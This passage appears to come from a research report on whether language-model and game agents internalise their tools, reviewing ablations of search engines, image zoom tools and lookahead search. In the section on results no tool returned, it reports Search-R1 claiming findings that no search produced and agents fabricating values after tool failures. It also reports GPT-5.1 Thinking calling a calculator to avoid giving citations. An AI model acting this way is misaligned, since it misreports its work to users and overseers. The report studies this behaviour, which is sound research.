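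In *Seer* (2026), by contrast, a simulator predicts what the tools would return along several branches before the agent makes a real tool call. A separate estimator scores where each branch leads, and the agent takes the first action of the branch that the search visited most. The real response then replaces the predicted one. This is lookahead because comparing the branches determines the agent's action, although a program outside the language model organises the search.

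A correct answer doesn't prove that the model's passages were accurate either. Fan and colleagues also trained models directly on test questions, using the majority answer as the target instead of the correct one. After this training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 6.2% on BrowseComp. It correctly answered 76 to a question about how many league goals an unnamed footballer had scored for a club before leaving in an exchange for another player. But the passage it wrote said that Daniel Sturridge had scored 76 goals for Manchester City before moving to Liverpool. Sturridge joined Liverpool from Chelsea, and the passage doesn't mention an exchange.

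Fan and colleagues found that making untrained models write more in each self-search attempt worked no better than sampling more short attempts with the same total number of tokens. One might expect more steps to help if self-search worked like a real search. They tried three methods: switching on extended thinking in Qwen3, letting models write queries and passages in separate steps for up to ten rounds, and adding "Wait, wait, wait" after an answer to prompt the model to reconsider.

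This is only weak evidence against the idea that the models were searching, because pass@k favours many short attempts. Suppose the same number of tokens is enough for either ten short attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, or two long ones, each with a 30% chance. The short attempts would have a pass@10 of 65% and the long ones a pass@2 of 51%, even though each long attempt is three times as likely to be right.

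In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, throughout the tested range of up to 100 attempts, although most of the questions needed only one fact.

### Keeping the recall and dropping the search format

Independent replications of SSRL are hard to find, but other experiments test whether its search format is necessary. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the plain-reasoning models trained without search tags, using a prompt that suggested breaking the question into pieces. With Bamboogle excluded, SSRL beat them by 7.0 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 4.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. The format may help somewhat, but the two methods also used different prompts. The plain-reasoning prompt described no format for queries or passages,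 so models could not be rewarded for following one.

Training can improve recall a great deal without any search format. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer directly, with no written reasoning, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The same model reached 48.0% when Fan and colleagues trained it with SSRL. The two scores aren't comparable, because Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers, while Fan and colleagues required an exact match.

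Exact-match scores can also exaggerate how much a model has learned to recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with ordinary reasoning and no search tags. Its exact-match accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 7.5% to 17.0%, but on a looser measure, which extracts the answer from the surrounding text, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 27.6%. Most of the exact-match gain therefore came from giving answers in the expected form. Fan and colleagues report only exact matches for their datasets, so part of the rise from 25.0% to 43.1% with SSRL may also come from better-formatted answers.

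Ma and Hewitt also read the model's reasoning. On many questions it got right only after training, it stated the correct answer earlier instead of reasoning more deeply. That looks more like better recall than a longer or more careful search.

Generating text can help a model recall a fact even when the text is meaningless. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a version of SimpleQA, accuracy with one attempt was 26.2% with this filler and 20.6% with reasoning switched off. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit depended partly on the amount of text. A model that does better when it writes out queries and passages may be benefiting partly from the extra tokens.

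The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. When they supplied the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning switched off, it recovered most of the improvement in pass@k that reasoning had produced. A self-written passage could help in the same way, by bringing up related facts that make the right answer easier to recall. However, when the model's reasoning contained invented facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

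## Changing what the search tool returns

An experimenter can leave the search tool in place and change only what it returns. The model reads the same prompt and can write the same requests, but it gets an empty result, irrelevant documents, a refusal or a short note. Removing the tool takes away both the request and the result, so the experimenter can't tell which of them helped.

Suppose the invented model, which answers 58 of 100 questions without its tool and 66 with it, makes its usual calls but gets only blank results. If it still answers 66, the gain came from writing the request, perhaps because doing so makes the model spell out what it needs to find. If it answers 58, the gain came from the results. It might also answer only 45, because a bad result can mislead a model or keep it calling until it runs out of turns. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* similarly fell below their closed-book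 scores when their library held no supporting documents.

### Training with a broken search engine

In a blog post of May 2026, one researcher described retraining Search-R1 with search engines that never returned anything useful. One returned three random documents for every query, and the other returned nothing. These runs used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which could search up to three times per question. As usual, the reward depended on the answer, and there was no penalty for searching.

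When the search tool returned random documents, all three models stopped searching, falling from about 1.1 searches per question to zero within about 150 training steps. When it returned empty results, one model increased from about 1.1 searches per question to 3.2. Another reached 4.5 and then stopped writing valid requests. Such high counts were possible because a model could write several queries in one turn. Others stayed near one search per question.

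Hu and colleagues derived a rule that explains much of this. Training increases tool use when C − D is positive and reduces it when C − D is negative, where C is the accuracy of attempts that use the tool and D is the accuracy of attempts that don't. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly without searching but only 20% after reading random documents. C − D is −0.10, so training makes searching rarer. If the search instead returns nothing and the model still answers 30% correctly, C − D is zero, and the reward doesn't discourage the useless searches.

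That explains why some models kept searching, but not why others searched more. The researcher attributes the increase to exploration by PPO, the algorithm used to train both of those models. An extra search also gives the model another round of reasoning before it answers, which might have raised its accuracy slightly even though the search returned nothing. Or the number of searches may simply have drifted, since the reward neither kept it stable nor pushed it down. Repeating the runs would help test for drift, which should sometimes lower the number of searches.

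A count of zero searches is ambiguous too, because a model that writes only gibberish also makes no searches, and most of the researcher's runs eventually broke down, even with a working search engine. Searches fell early in all three runs with random documents, which suggests that those models learned to stop searching. Steady accuracy while the searches disappeared would be stronger evidence.

Even with a working search engine, the number of searches often had little to do with the question. Five of the eight 3-billion-weight models searched almost exactly once per question, whether it required one fact or several. But all eight 7-billion-weight models searched more on the harder questions, by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 searches.

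A model may need little readable reasoning to answer correctly. When one of the broken-down models was asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law was, it began in English and then slid into fragments of computer code and several other languages. It still answered "Donald Trump" and received the full reward for the answer, most likely because it recalled a well-known fact.

### A search engine that reports failure

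An ordinary search engine returns its best matches even when nothing in its index answers the query, so a failed search looks like a successful one. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested how agents respond when the tool returns a refusal instead. The agents received no further training for the experiment.

The team used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each agent answered every question with the full index, and again after the software had deleted the articles that supported the answer and any other passage containing the answer. The team checked all 266,969 passages shown to the agents after the deletion and found the answer in none of them, so any correct answer had to come from the model.

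With the altered index, the tool either returned irrelevant passages, as an ordinary search engine would, or sent a refusal saying "No reliable results were found for this query" and that the index might lack the necessary information. The table shows percentages, averaged over the two datasets, for six of the seven agents. It leaves out Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team tested under fewer conditions. An agent "declined" if it answered "unknown" or something equivalent.

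| Agent | Declined, irrelevant passages | Declined, refusal | Correct, irrelevant passages | Correct, refusal | Correct, full index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 94 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 57 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 41 | 45 | 56 |
| Search-R1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 39 |

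When the search tool returned the refusal, the two Qwen3 models declined an average of 97% of questions, up from 23%, and their share of wrong answers fell from 72% to under 3%. These models clearly respond to what the tool returns. They also stopped giving most of the few correct answers they had given from memory.

Irrelevant passages influenced the answers too. With ordinary search on the altered index, 65% of the agents' wrong answers contained words copied from a passage they had been shown. Averaged over the Qwen3 models and Haiku, a warning that the passages might be irrelevant raised the share of declined questions only from 24.4% to 29.2%. The share rose to 79.4% when the passages were replaced with an empty list, to 83.7% with the explained refusal, and to 92.5% with a refusal that also suggested answering "unknown".

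Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the refusal and answered from memory. On average, they got 39% of the questions right after refusals, 37% with irrelevant passages and 54% with the full index, so they kept most of their accuracy without any useful documents. Claude also often searched for an answer it already suspected, so Chandradevan and colleagues had to remove passages containing the answer more often for the Claude models than for the others.

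Sonnet's low rate of declining may be a slight undercount. After refusals, about 24% of its attempts ended without an answer the team could score as correct, wrong or declined, and some of these may have been other ways of declining to guess.

An instruction in the system prompt, which an agent receives before the question, had more effect on these two models. Chandradevan and colleagues told them to answer "unknown" when the search results contained no supporting evidence. With irrelevant passages, this raised the share of declined questions to 17%. But for Opus, most of the extra abstentions replaced correct answers. On Natural Questions, its share of declined questions rose by 21 percentage points, while correct answers fell by 19 points and wrong answers by 2. The instruction made the model decline questions it could have answered from memory, and evidently did little to help it tell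 which of its remembered answers were correct.

### Results that no tool returned

When the search tool returned refusals, Search-R1 searched more and then answered anyway. Its average number of searches rose from 2.9 to 4.6 on Natural Questions and from 3.5 to 5.2 on HotpotQA. In 72% of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four refusals in a row, it wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

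Polonius is Laertes's father in *Hamlet*, so the model probably recalled a real fact and presented it as a search result. Such claims were usually less accurate, since Search-R1 answered about 94% of the questions incorrectly after refusals.

Search-R1's training reward gives it some reason to guess. A wrong answer and "unknown" both earn 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing is always at least as good. The comparison with the other agents is not quite fair, because their prompt told them to write "unknown" if they couldn't answer, and Search-R1's didn't. But even when the search tool's refusal suggested answering "unknown", Search-R1 declined only about 5% of the questions.

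Its 5% accuracy after refusals is compatible with the 27.6% closed-book accuracy that Lin and colleagues measured. Chandradevan and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions and questions whose answers were numbers or years, some of which are easy to guess. The refusals may also have lowered the score. A closed-book test on the same 557 questions would separate the two effects.

An invented result is easier to identify when the model can't know the right one. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) covers tools in 16 domains and eight kinds of failure. The agent needs a value it can get only by calling a tool, and the tool returns nothing usable, so the agent can't have remembered any value it then states.

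Whether the tool signalled its failure mattered more than which of the tested prompts the agent received. An instruction developed in the study also reduced dishonest replies about tenfold in domains not used to develop it. Together with the Qwen3 results, these findings suggest that many agents treat a failure as data when the tool doesn't signal it, but respond sensibly when it does. Search-R1 is an exception, at least for refusals.

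Models may also call tools for reasons other than getting the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking used a calculator to avoid giving citations, which OpenAI classes as deceptive, and it checks for the same behaviour in its safety tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking. A count of tool calls would include this as ordinary tool use.

### Wrong pictures from a zoom tool

Cui and colleagues cite two studies of image tools as evidence that the images the tools return often matter little. One of them, *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), replaced every enlarged crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture, and tested six models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail.

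The wrong crops changed the accuracy of DeepEyes and Thyme by between −1.6 and +1.3 points. Pixel Reasoner lost 2 to 15 points, Mini-o3 lost 50 to 64, and two versions of Qwen3-VL lost 15 to 61. The claim that returned images have little effect therefore holds for only some models.

The largest losses don't measure how much the tool had helped. On V\*, Mini-o3 scored 87.8% with the zoom tool, 82.3% without it and 23.6% with wrong crops. It often detected that a crop didn't match its request and called the tool again, and 84.8% of its attempts reached the limit on calls. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below its normal level. Mini-o3 therefore responds to what the tool returns, even though removing the tool lowers its accuracy on V\* by only 5.5 points.

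Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. For a multiple-choice question, they defined g as the probability the model gives to the right option minus the probability it gives to the most likely wrong one. They measured g before a call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a wrong crop. The difference between the last two is the visual evidence gain, since only the crop's content differs between them.

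For DeepEyes on V\*, a call that returned the real crop raised g by 0.41 on average, and the same call with a wrong crop raised it by 0.36, so the real crop added only 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.36 to the call itself. But DeepEyes normally answers after a call, so forcing it to answer before the call may produce an unusually low g. For Qwen3-VL-8B, real crops raised g by 0.20 and wrong crops had almost no effect.

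Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort the attempts into groups. One group, "Calling Without Looking", includes attempts in which no crop made a noticeable positive difference and attempts in which the model was already nearly certain of the right option before its first call. On V\*, 72.8% of DeepEyes's attempts and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's fell into this group.

The label fits DeepEyes better than Qwen3-VL-8B, which lost 60.7 points on V\* when every crop was wrong and so can't have been ignoring its crops. The model seems to use crops even when it doesn't need them, and in those cases a correct crop doesn't help but a wrong one can still do harm. Most of the benefit came from the 20.9% of attempts in which the model was not already certain, a crop helped, and the model stopped calling the tool in time.

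### A note in place of the picture

The other study, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), avoids testing the model on bad results that were absent from its training. It trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 worked examples of image-tool use. One version received the images its tools produced. The other received only a short note that the image had been skipped, in both training and testing.

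Across six benchmarks, the version with images averaged 69.8% and the version with notes averaged 71.2%. Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is the text the model writes before the result arrives, which states what to look for and where. In one example, the model asks for the lower-left part of a picture to check a motorcyclist's helmet. It gets only the note but still answers correctly that the helmet is white.

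The model can still look at the helmet in the original picture, so the task is computation-bound. A search agent that receives a note instead of a document has no other source for the fact, unless it already knows it.

The comparison also has a weak baseline. Before this training, the same model averaged 73.9% on the six benchmarks when it answered directly, better than either trained version, but only 60.8% when given tools. The training therefore mostly repaired harm done by the tool-calling format. The result shows that the model could recover without seeing returned images, but not that it could replace a tool that had improved its answers. Shao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the 1.4-point difference between them may be due to chance.

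They do provide some evidence that the text before the result matters. They trained smaller versions on 9,500 examples with parts of each call removed. The average across three benchmarks was 73.1% with both the reasoning and the coordinates, 66.3% without the coordinates, and 61.8% without the reasoning.

A further test is less convincing. Shao and colleagues gave another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 1,000 questions from the training data. It answered 51.2% correctly from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, and 73.1% with the text of the tool call instead of the image. But that text came from worked examples written by a model that had seen the image, so it could include details such as an object's colour or position. The test shows that the text contains useful information, but not that writing it would help a model find that information.

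During further reinforcement learning, the version with images stopped calling its tools by step 300. The version with notes settled at a call rate of 75%, though its calls never returned a picture. As with the empty search engine, rewarding correct answers did not eliminate calls with empty results.

### Habit, recall and internal search

The clearest sign of a retained habit is that a model keeps calling a tool when the results cannot help. Examples are the retrained models' continued queries to an empty search engine and the remaining calculator calls in the Countdown experiment. Search-R1's repeated searches after refusals are less clear evidence, because trying another query is reasonable when the first one fails. Search-R1 also reported findings it never received, which looks more like habit because its queries in training normally returned passages to report on.

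The simplest explanation for the correct answers from Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 is that the models mostly recalled them. No passage contained the answer, and the models' queries suggest that they often had an answer in mind before searching. Some of these answers could still have involved internal search, which can't be distinguished from recall by accuracy alone.

In the image experiments, writing down what to look for and where may help a model use a picture it already has, which is a different process from habit or recall. Neither this nor any other behaviour in these experiments requires the model to generate several candidate answers and compare them. Retrieval tasks may be poorly suited to detecting internal search, because remembering one fact is so often enough. In a game or a planning problem, a model may have to compare possible actions to choose well.

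## Game and planning agents without their lookahead

Programs that play board games often have a lookahead tool. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, combined such a tool with a neural network, and its successors AlphaZero and MuZero follow the same basic design. Unlike Search-R1, whose loss excludes the search engine's results, these programs train the network to reproduce what the search found, so they should be the agents most likely to keep playing well without their search tool.

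### How a network learns from its own search

The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible move, called the policy, and an estimate of how well the game will go from there, called the value. To choose a move, the program runs a tree search, which builds a branching record of possible continuations one simulation at a time. It could also skip the search and play the move the policy rates most probable.

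Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches an untried move. The program adds the resulting position to the tree, and the network estimates its value. The program then uses that estimate to update the average value of every move along the path.

Inside the tree, the program always follows the move with the highest score. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, give MuZero's scoring rule, which for searches of ordinary size is close to

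score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

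In an invented example, the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. After 100 simulations, A has 79 visits and an average value of 0.50, while B has 21 visits and an average of 0.55. Their scores are about 0.61 and 0.72, so the next simulation explores B. If B's average then rises to 0.65 as the search looks further ahead, B might finish with 210 of 300 visits.

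The program chooses its move according to these visits, so it now favours B. It also trains the network to predict the visit shares, which moves the policy for this position from 70% A and 30% B towards 30% A and 70% B. The next search starts from this better policy and may improve on it again. Switching off the search at test time is therefore a tool ablation that leaves a network trained to predict the search's results.

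### What chess programs lose without their search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran this test on AlphaZero and on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. They rated the programs on the Elo scale in a tournament with 400 games per pair. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to winning about 91% of the available game points. They also gave the programs 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring an exact sequence of moves.

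| | AlphaZero, Elo | AlphaZero, puzzles solved | Leela, Elo | Leela, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Value only | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

AlphaZero's rating fell by 693 Elo points when it played from its policy alone, without search, and Leela's fell by 566. Under the Elo formula, the full AlphaZero would score about 98% against its own policy. The networks clearly did not fully replace the search.

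Removing search appears to hurt less on puzzles than in full games, especially for Leela. A game requires dozens of sound moves in a row, and a strong opponent may need only one mistake to win, so a modest drop in accuracy per position can lose many games.

By this report's definition, the "value only" version still does a very shallow search, looking one move ahead. A program outside the network tries every legal move, gets the network's value for each resulting position and plays the move with the best value.

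Finding out how much the networks gained from training with search would require a comparison with networks that trained without it.

### Search during training and search during play

Hamrick and colleagues came close to that comparison with MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, learns its own model of how the game responds to each move. MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search produces the targets that the policy learns to predict. It also chooses the training moves, which determine what experience the agent learns from, and the moves in the final test. The team switched these uses on and off separately.

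The experiments covered eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three video games and three tasks in controlling a simulated body. Each version ran ten times per task, with scores scaled so that 0 was an untrained network and 100 was the full MuZero.

| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| Only to set training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7 |
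| For both during training, but not in the test | 90.3 |
| For both during training, and in the test | 100 |

Removing search from the test lowered the typical agent's score by about 10 points, and removing it from training as well lowered the score by another 44. The 44-point drop is the best evidence so far of what this report calls internalisation, because the agents in both rows played without search and differed in how they had trained.

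However, the agent with no deep search still looked one step ahead to compute its training targets. It also learned to predict only one step into the future, while the others learned to predict five, so some of the 44 points may come from the longer prediction task.

The middle rows also show that imitation was only part of the benefit. When search chose the moves during training but the policy learned from one-step targets, the score still rose by 20 points, because better moves took the agent into situations it could learn more from. A search tool can therefore improve tool-free play even if the network doesn't learn to do the tool's computation.

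Training the network to imitate a search that looked only two moves ahead still gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. The network evidently didn't need long chains of future moves to learn a strong policy, which makes it less likely that the policy reproduces such chains internally.

The median doesn't show the large differences between tasks. Search at test time added little on most of them but was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up and balance a jointed pendulum. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, don't require sophisticated reasoning. If an agent performs almost as well without search in such an environment, that is little evidence about whether it can plan without the tool.

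### An agent that decides how to look ahead

In MuZero, a fixed procedure runs the search. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) instead gave their agent a learned model of the game and let the agent learn how to use it. Before each real move, the agent takes 19 imagined steps. At each step it chooses an imagined move and whether to continue from there or jump back to the present position. It can look at most five moves ahead. Only real moves earn a reward, so the imagined steps increase the agent's reward only if they lead to better play.

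This agent chooses its own queries, which makes it closer to a language model calling a search engine. It learned to search in ways that differ from standard tree search. In Sokoban, for example, it returned to the current state of the game when an imagined move had pushed a box into a position the agent couldn't recover from.

After 50 million frames of training, an agent with a lookahead tool solved 94.5% of Sokoban levels. An agent trained with the same learning algorithm but without the tool solved 56.7%. The first agent still had its tool during the test, so the difference combines the tool's help during play with anything the agent had learned from training with it.

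A second experiment, on 57 Atari video games, comes closer to separating the two. Inside its model of the game, Thinker also trains a "base policy" to predict the agent's real moves. This policy can play without lookahead, and its median score was 160% of a human player's, on a scale where random play scores zero. The agent with lookahead scored 261%, and the agent trained without the tool scored 102%.

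If the base policy counts as the agent without its tool, the tool gap is 101 points and the gain over the agent trained without the tool is 58. But the base policy is a separate part of the system, and its network also learns to predict the agent's later moves and how well the game will go. Training on those predictions could have helped the network learn useful things about the games even if the agent had never looked ahead. Most of the games also had only one training run.

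The effect of removing lookahead varied widely between games. In Chopper Command, a shooting game, the agent scored 843,973 with lookahead and 43,691 with the base policy alone. In Alien the two scores were almost identical, and in Asterix the base policy scored 238,993, compared with 85,254 with lookahead. Chung and colleagues think lookahead helps most when the agent has to predict where fast-moving objects will go, and least when a single move changes little.

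### When the policy beats the search

Planning problems let researchers test an agent on tasks much larger than those it trained on. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained a network with best-first search. This search keeps a list of every option it has found but not yet explored and always continues with the most promising one, so it can return to a branch it had left. It ranks each option by the number of steps taken so far plus twice the network's estimate of the steps remaining. The results of each search then improve the network's estimates.

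The team tested the network both by letting it pick each move directly and by using it to guide a new search. They also compared it with Lifted HER, an earlier method that uses the same kind of network but trains it without best-first search. Lifted HER explores one step at a time and learns from failures by treating whatever the agent achieved as if it had been the goal. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

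| Problems | Search-trained network, no search in test | Same network with search | Lifted HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10×10 grid | 68 | 100 | 31 |
| PushWorld, easiest level | 47 | 100 | – |
| Sokoban, much larger grids | 14 | 32 | 8 |
| Blocksworld, many more blocks | 100 | 79 | 98 |
| Transport, many more objects | 73 | 57 | 96 |
| Spanner, many more objects | 100 | 27 | 97 |

Removing the search hurt performance badly in Sokoban and in PushWorld, a similar game with more complicated shapes. In the last three rows, the network did better without the search, but this doesn't mean it had learned a better search of its own.

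For these large problems, the search had to stop after exploring 10,000 options or after an hour. Some of the competition's problems offer so many moves, over 46 million possible first moves in one extreme case, that a search can reach its limit near the start. Aichmüller and colleagues add that the network was good at ranking the moves available in one position but poor at comparing positions across the whole tree. Search needs both skills, but direct play needs only the first. The team also chose the final network by how well it played without search, which may have slightly favoured direct play.

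Comparing the search-trained network with Lifted HER gives a rough idea of what training with search contributed. When neither used search in the test, the search-trained network solved over twice as many problems as Lifted HER on the 10×10 Sokoban grids, but its solve rate on Transport was 23 percentage points lower. The two methods differ in more than their use of search, but the results suggest that training with search improved performance without it on some problems and may have reduced it on others.

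In Blocksworld, the training problems had at most 29 blocks and the test problems had up to 488. Solutions averaged 444 moves. The network can't have memorised them, but it didn't need to search for them, because unstacking everything onto the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up solves any Blocksworld problem. Aichmüller and colleagues describe a similarly simple strategy for Spanner, that of picking up every spanner along the way.

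The network also runs the same number of processing rounds however many blocks there are, so it is very unlikely to work through hundreds of future moves before each choice. A general rule for picking a sensible next move explains the result much better.

Sokoban has no known simple rule of this kind, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network without search did much worse on Sokoban, as one would expect if it had learned good rules of thumb but could not check the results of following them.

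### Stored results of search

The main alternative explanation to internal search is that the network has learned to recognize patterns from the results of past searches. Suppose that searches during training repeatedly find that sacrificing a rook wins when the enemy king is trapped behind its own pawns. The network can learn to give that sacrifice a high probability in similar positions. It then plays the right move at once, without considering other moves or the opponent's replies.

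The main experiment by Ruoss and colleagues shows how much a network can store this way. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the judgements of Stockfish 16, a conventional chess engine that relies on search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, taken from 10 million human games. The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, learned to predict the chance of winning Stockfish gave each move.

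To play, a program gets the transformer's prediction for every legal move and picks the move with the highest one. As in the value-only version of AlphaZero, a program outside the network makes the final comparison. A smaller version trained to predict Stockfish's best move directly was about 250 Elo points weaker than one that scored every move, even with the same number of training examples. Ruoss and colleagues think this may be largely because the weaker model learned only from the best moves, while the other learned from both good and bad ones.

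The largest transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles and reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs online, it reached only 2299. In the tournament, it was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had produced its training data. With that gap, it would be expected to score about 9% of the points in games between the two.

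The online games also used some search. When the transformer's five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice. Without this help, the transformer sometimes failed to finish a won game because it switched between ways of winning without completing any of them.

That behaviour is only weak evidence against internal search. It looks as if the network stored which positions were winning without storing how to win them. But the training data scored every forced win at 100%, whether it took three moves or five, so even a network that searched internally would have learned to score them alike.

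Ruoss and colleagues rule out memorisation because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. That small overlap rules out looking up whole positions, but a network can still recognise a familiar pattern in a position it has never seen.

They also varied the number of layers, or stages of processing, without changing the number of weights. Each layer could carry out one step of a search, so a deeper network might look further ahead. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers can also help a network recognise more complicated patterns, so even a steady rise in accuracy would have been consistent with either search or better pattern recognition.

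Newer networks play strongly without search too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, choosing each move in a single pass, won all five games against a person rated above 2100. However, this was a small test against only one player.

### Search that the model writes out

Internal search is easier to identify when a model writes it down. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) compares search run by an external program with search that the language model writes out as text. In the written search, the model lists possible moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions, and then names its move. If the model chooses that move by comparing its evaluations, this is internal search by this report's definition, and the model can still do it without the external program.

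Here too, the models may rely on stored results. Their chess training data included 54.3 billion move values, and the team used Stockfish 16 to evaluate the positions, so each estimate a model writes may draw on searches Stockfish ran earlier. The model might also recognise the best move immediately and then write a search that leads to it.

An experimenter could check this by changing the written estimates before the model names its move. If the model had rated move A above move B and the experimenter swapped the two numbers, a model that used the comparison should switch to B, while one that had already chosen A would probably keep it.

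### Tests that could separate search from recognition

Larger problems help test for search only if they require more lookahead. Larger Blocksworld problems don't, because the same rule works with 30 blocks or 500. A better test would keep the size of a Sokoban level fixed and vary how many moves pass before a bad push causes trouble. A network that relies on recognition should do badly when the trouble comes late and the level looks unlike those it trained on, while one that searches should do well up to the depth it can manage and then get worse.

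Another test is to use unfamiliar positions, where stored patterns should be less useful. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) does this with a transformer trained on the judgements of a newer Stockfish. Its title describes the result as compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways, but a network could do that without comparing future moves.

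Failure in unfamiliar positions is ambiguous too, because a search depends on its estimates of where each move leads. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly. Searching with a perfect simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than ones trained on those mazes. So even a real search can fail in new surroundings if the values that guide it are wrong.

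The most informative positions would come in pairs that look almost the same but have different best moves. In chess, for instance, moving one distant pawn might give the opponent an escape four moves later. A network that responds to the general pattern would tend to play the same move in both positions, while one that follows the consequences should change its move, provided it can look that far ahead. The pairs would have to be new to the network, or it might have learned the exception from earlier searches.

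Another test is to give the network more computation before it moves. This can't be done with the chess transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation for each prediction, but it can be done with models that write out their reasoning and networks that can repeat part of their computation. If the extra computation helps mainly in positions that require more lookahead, the network is probably working something out step by step. If it doesn't help, the result is inconclusive, because even agents that do search don't always benefit from more of it. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell by 4.7 points.

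In Sokoban, DRC is a promising candidate for this last test. It is a network designed to make planning easier, but it has no lookahead tool and no separate model of the game. In the comparison by Chung and colleagues, it solved 92% of levels after 50 million frames, only slightly fewer than Thinker with its tool. If DRC searches internally, it learned to do so without a search tool. Determining whether it does would take evidence from its internal activations, because its score can't show this.

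## Looking for search inside the model

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers can use them to help tell whether the network works out where a move leads or recognises a familiar kind of position.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. This definition is stricter than the one used so far, which requires a process to compare candidates but not to represent an objective explicitly.

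*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) instead judges planning by behaviour. It asks whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. For many purposes the definition need not, but such a network might only have stored the results of its tool's searches.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a network has to choose between move A, which wins a piece at once, and move B, which wins the game three moves later. If it searches, its activations should contain information about both moves and where they lead. Researchers can look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to extract a given piece of information from activations. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, and a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. If the probe finds only the move the network is about to play,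 that doesn't show that the network considered other moves.

A searching network should also compare the moves, so it might favour A in its early layers and switch to B in later ones. But a network that first applied a crude rule, such as taking any undefended piece, and then a better one would switch in the same way.

Researchers can test whether the network uses this information by changing it. If it does, altering the activations so that B no longer appears to win should make the network play A. That switch would be causal evidence, but a large change may instead disrupt the network, or push it towards A without affecting any comparison between A and B. A convincing intervention therefore needs a specific prediction and a control that makes random changes of the same size.

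A network that searches should also do better with more computation, but so might a network that needs several rounds of processing to recognise a complicated position.

Each of the four kinds of evidence can be explained without search, but the explanations differ. If a network showed all four on the same problems, its choices would be hard to explain without search.

### Extra time in Sokoban

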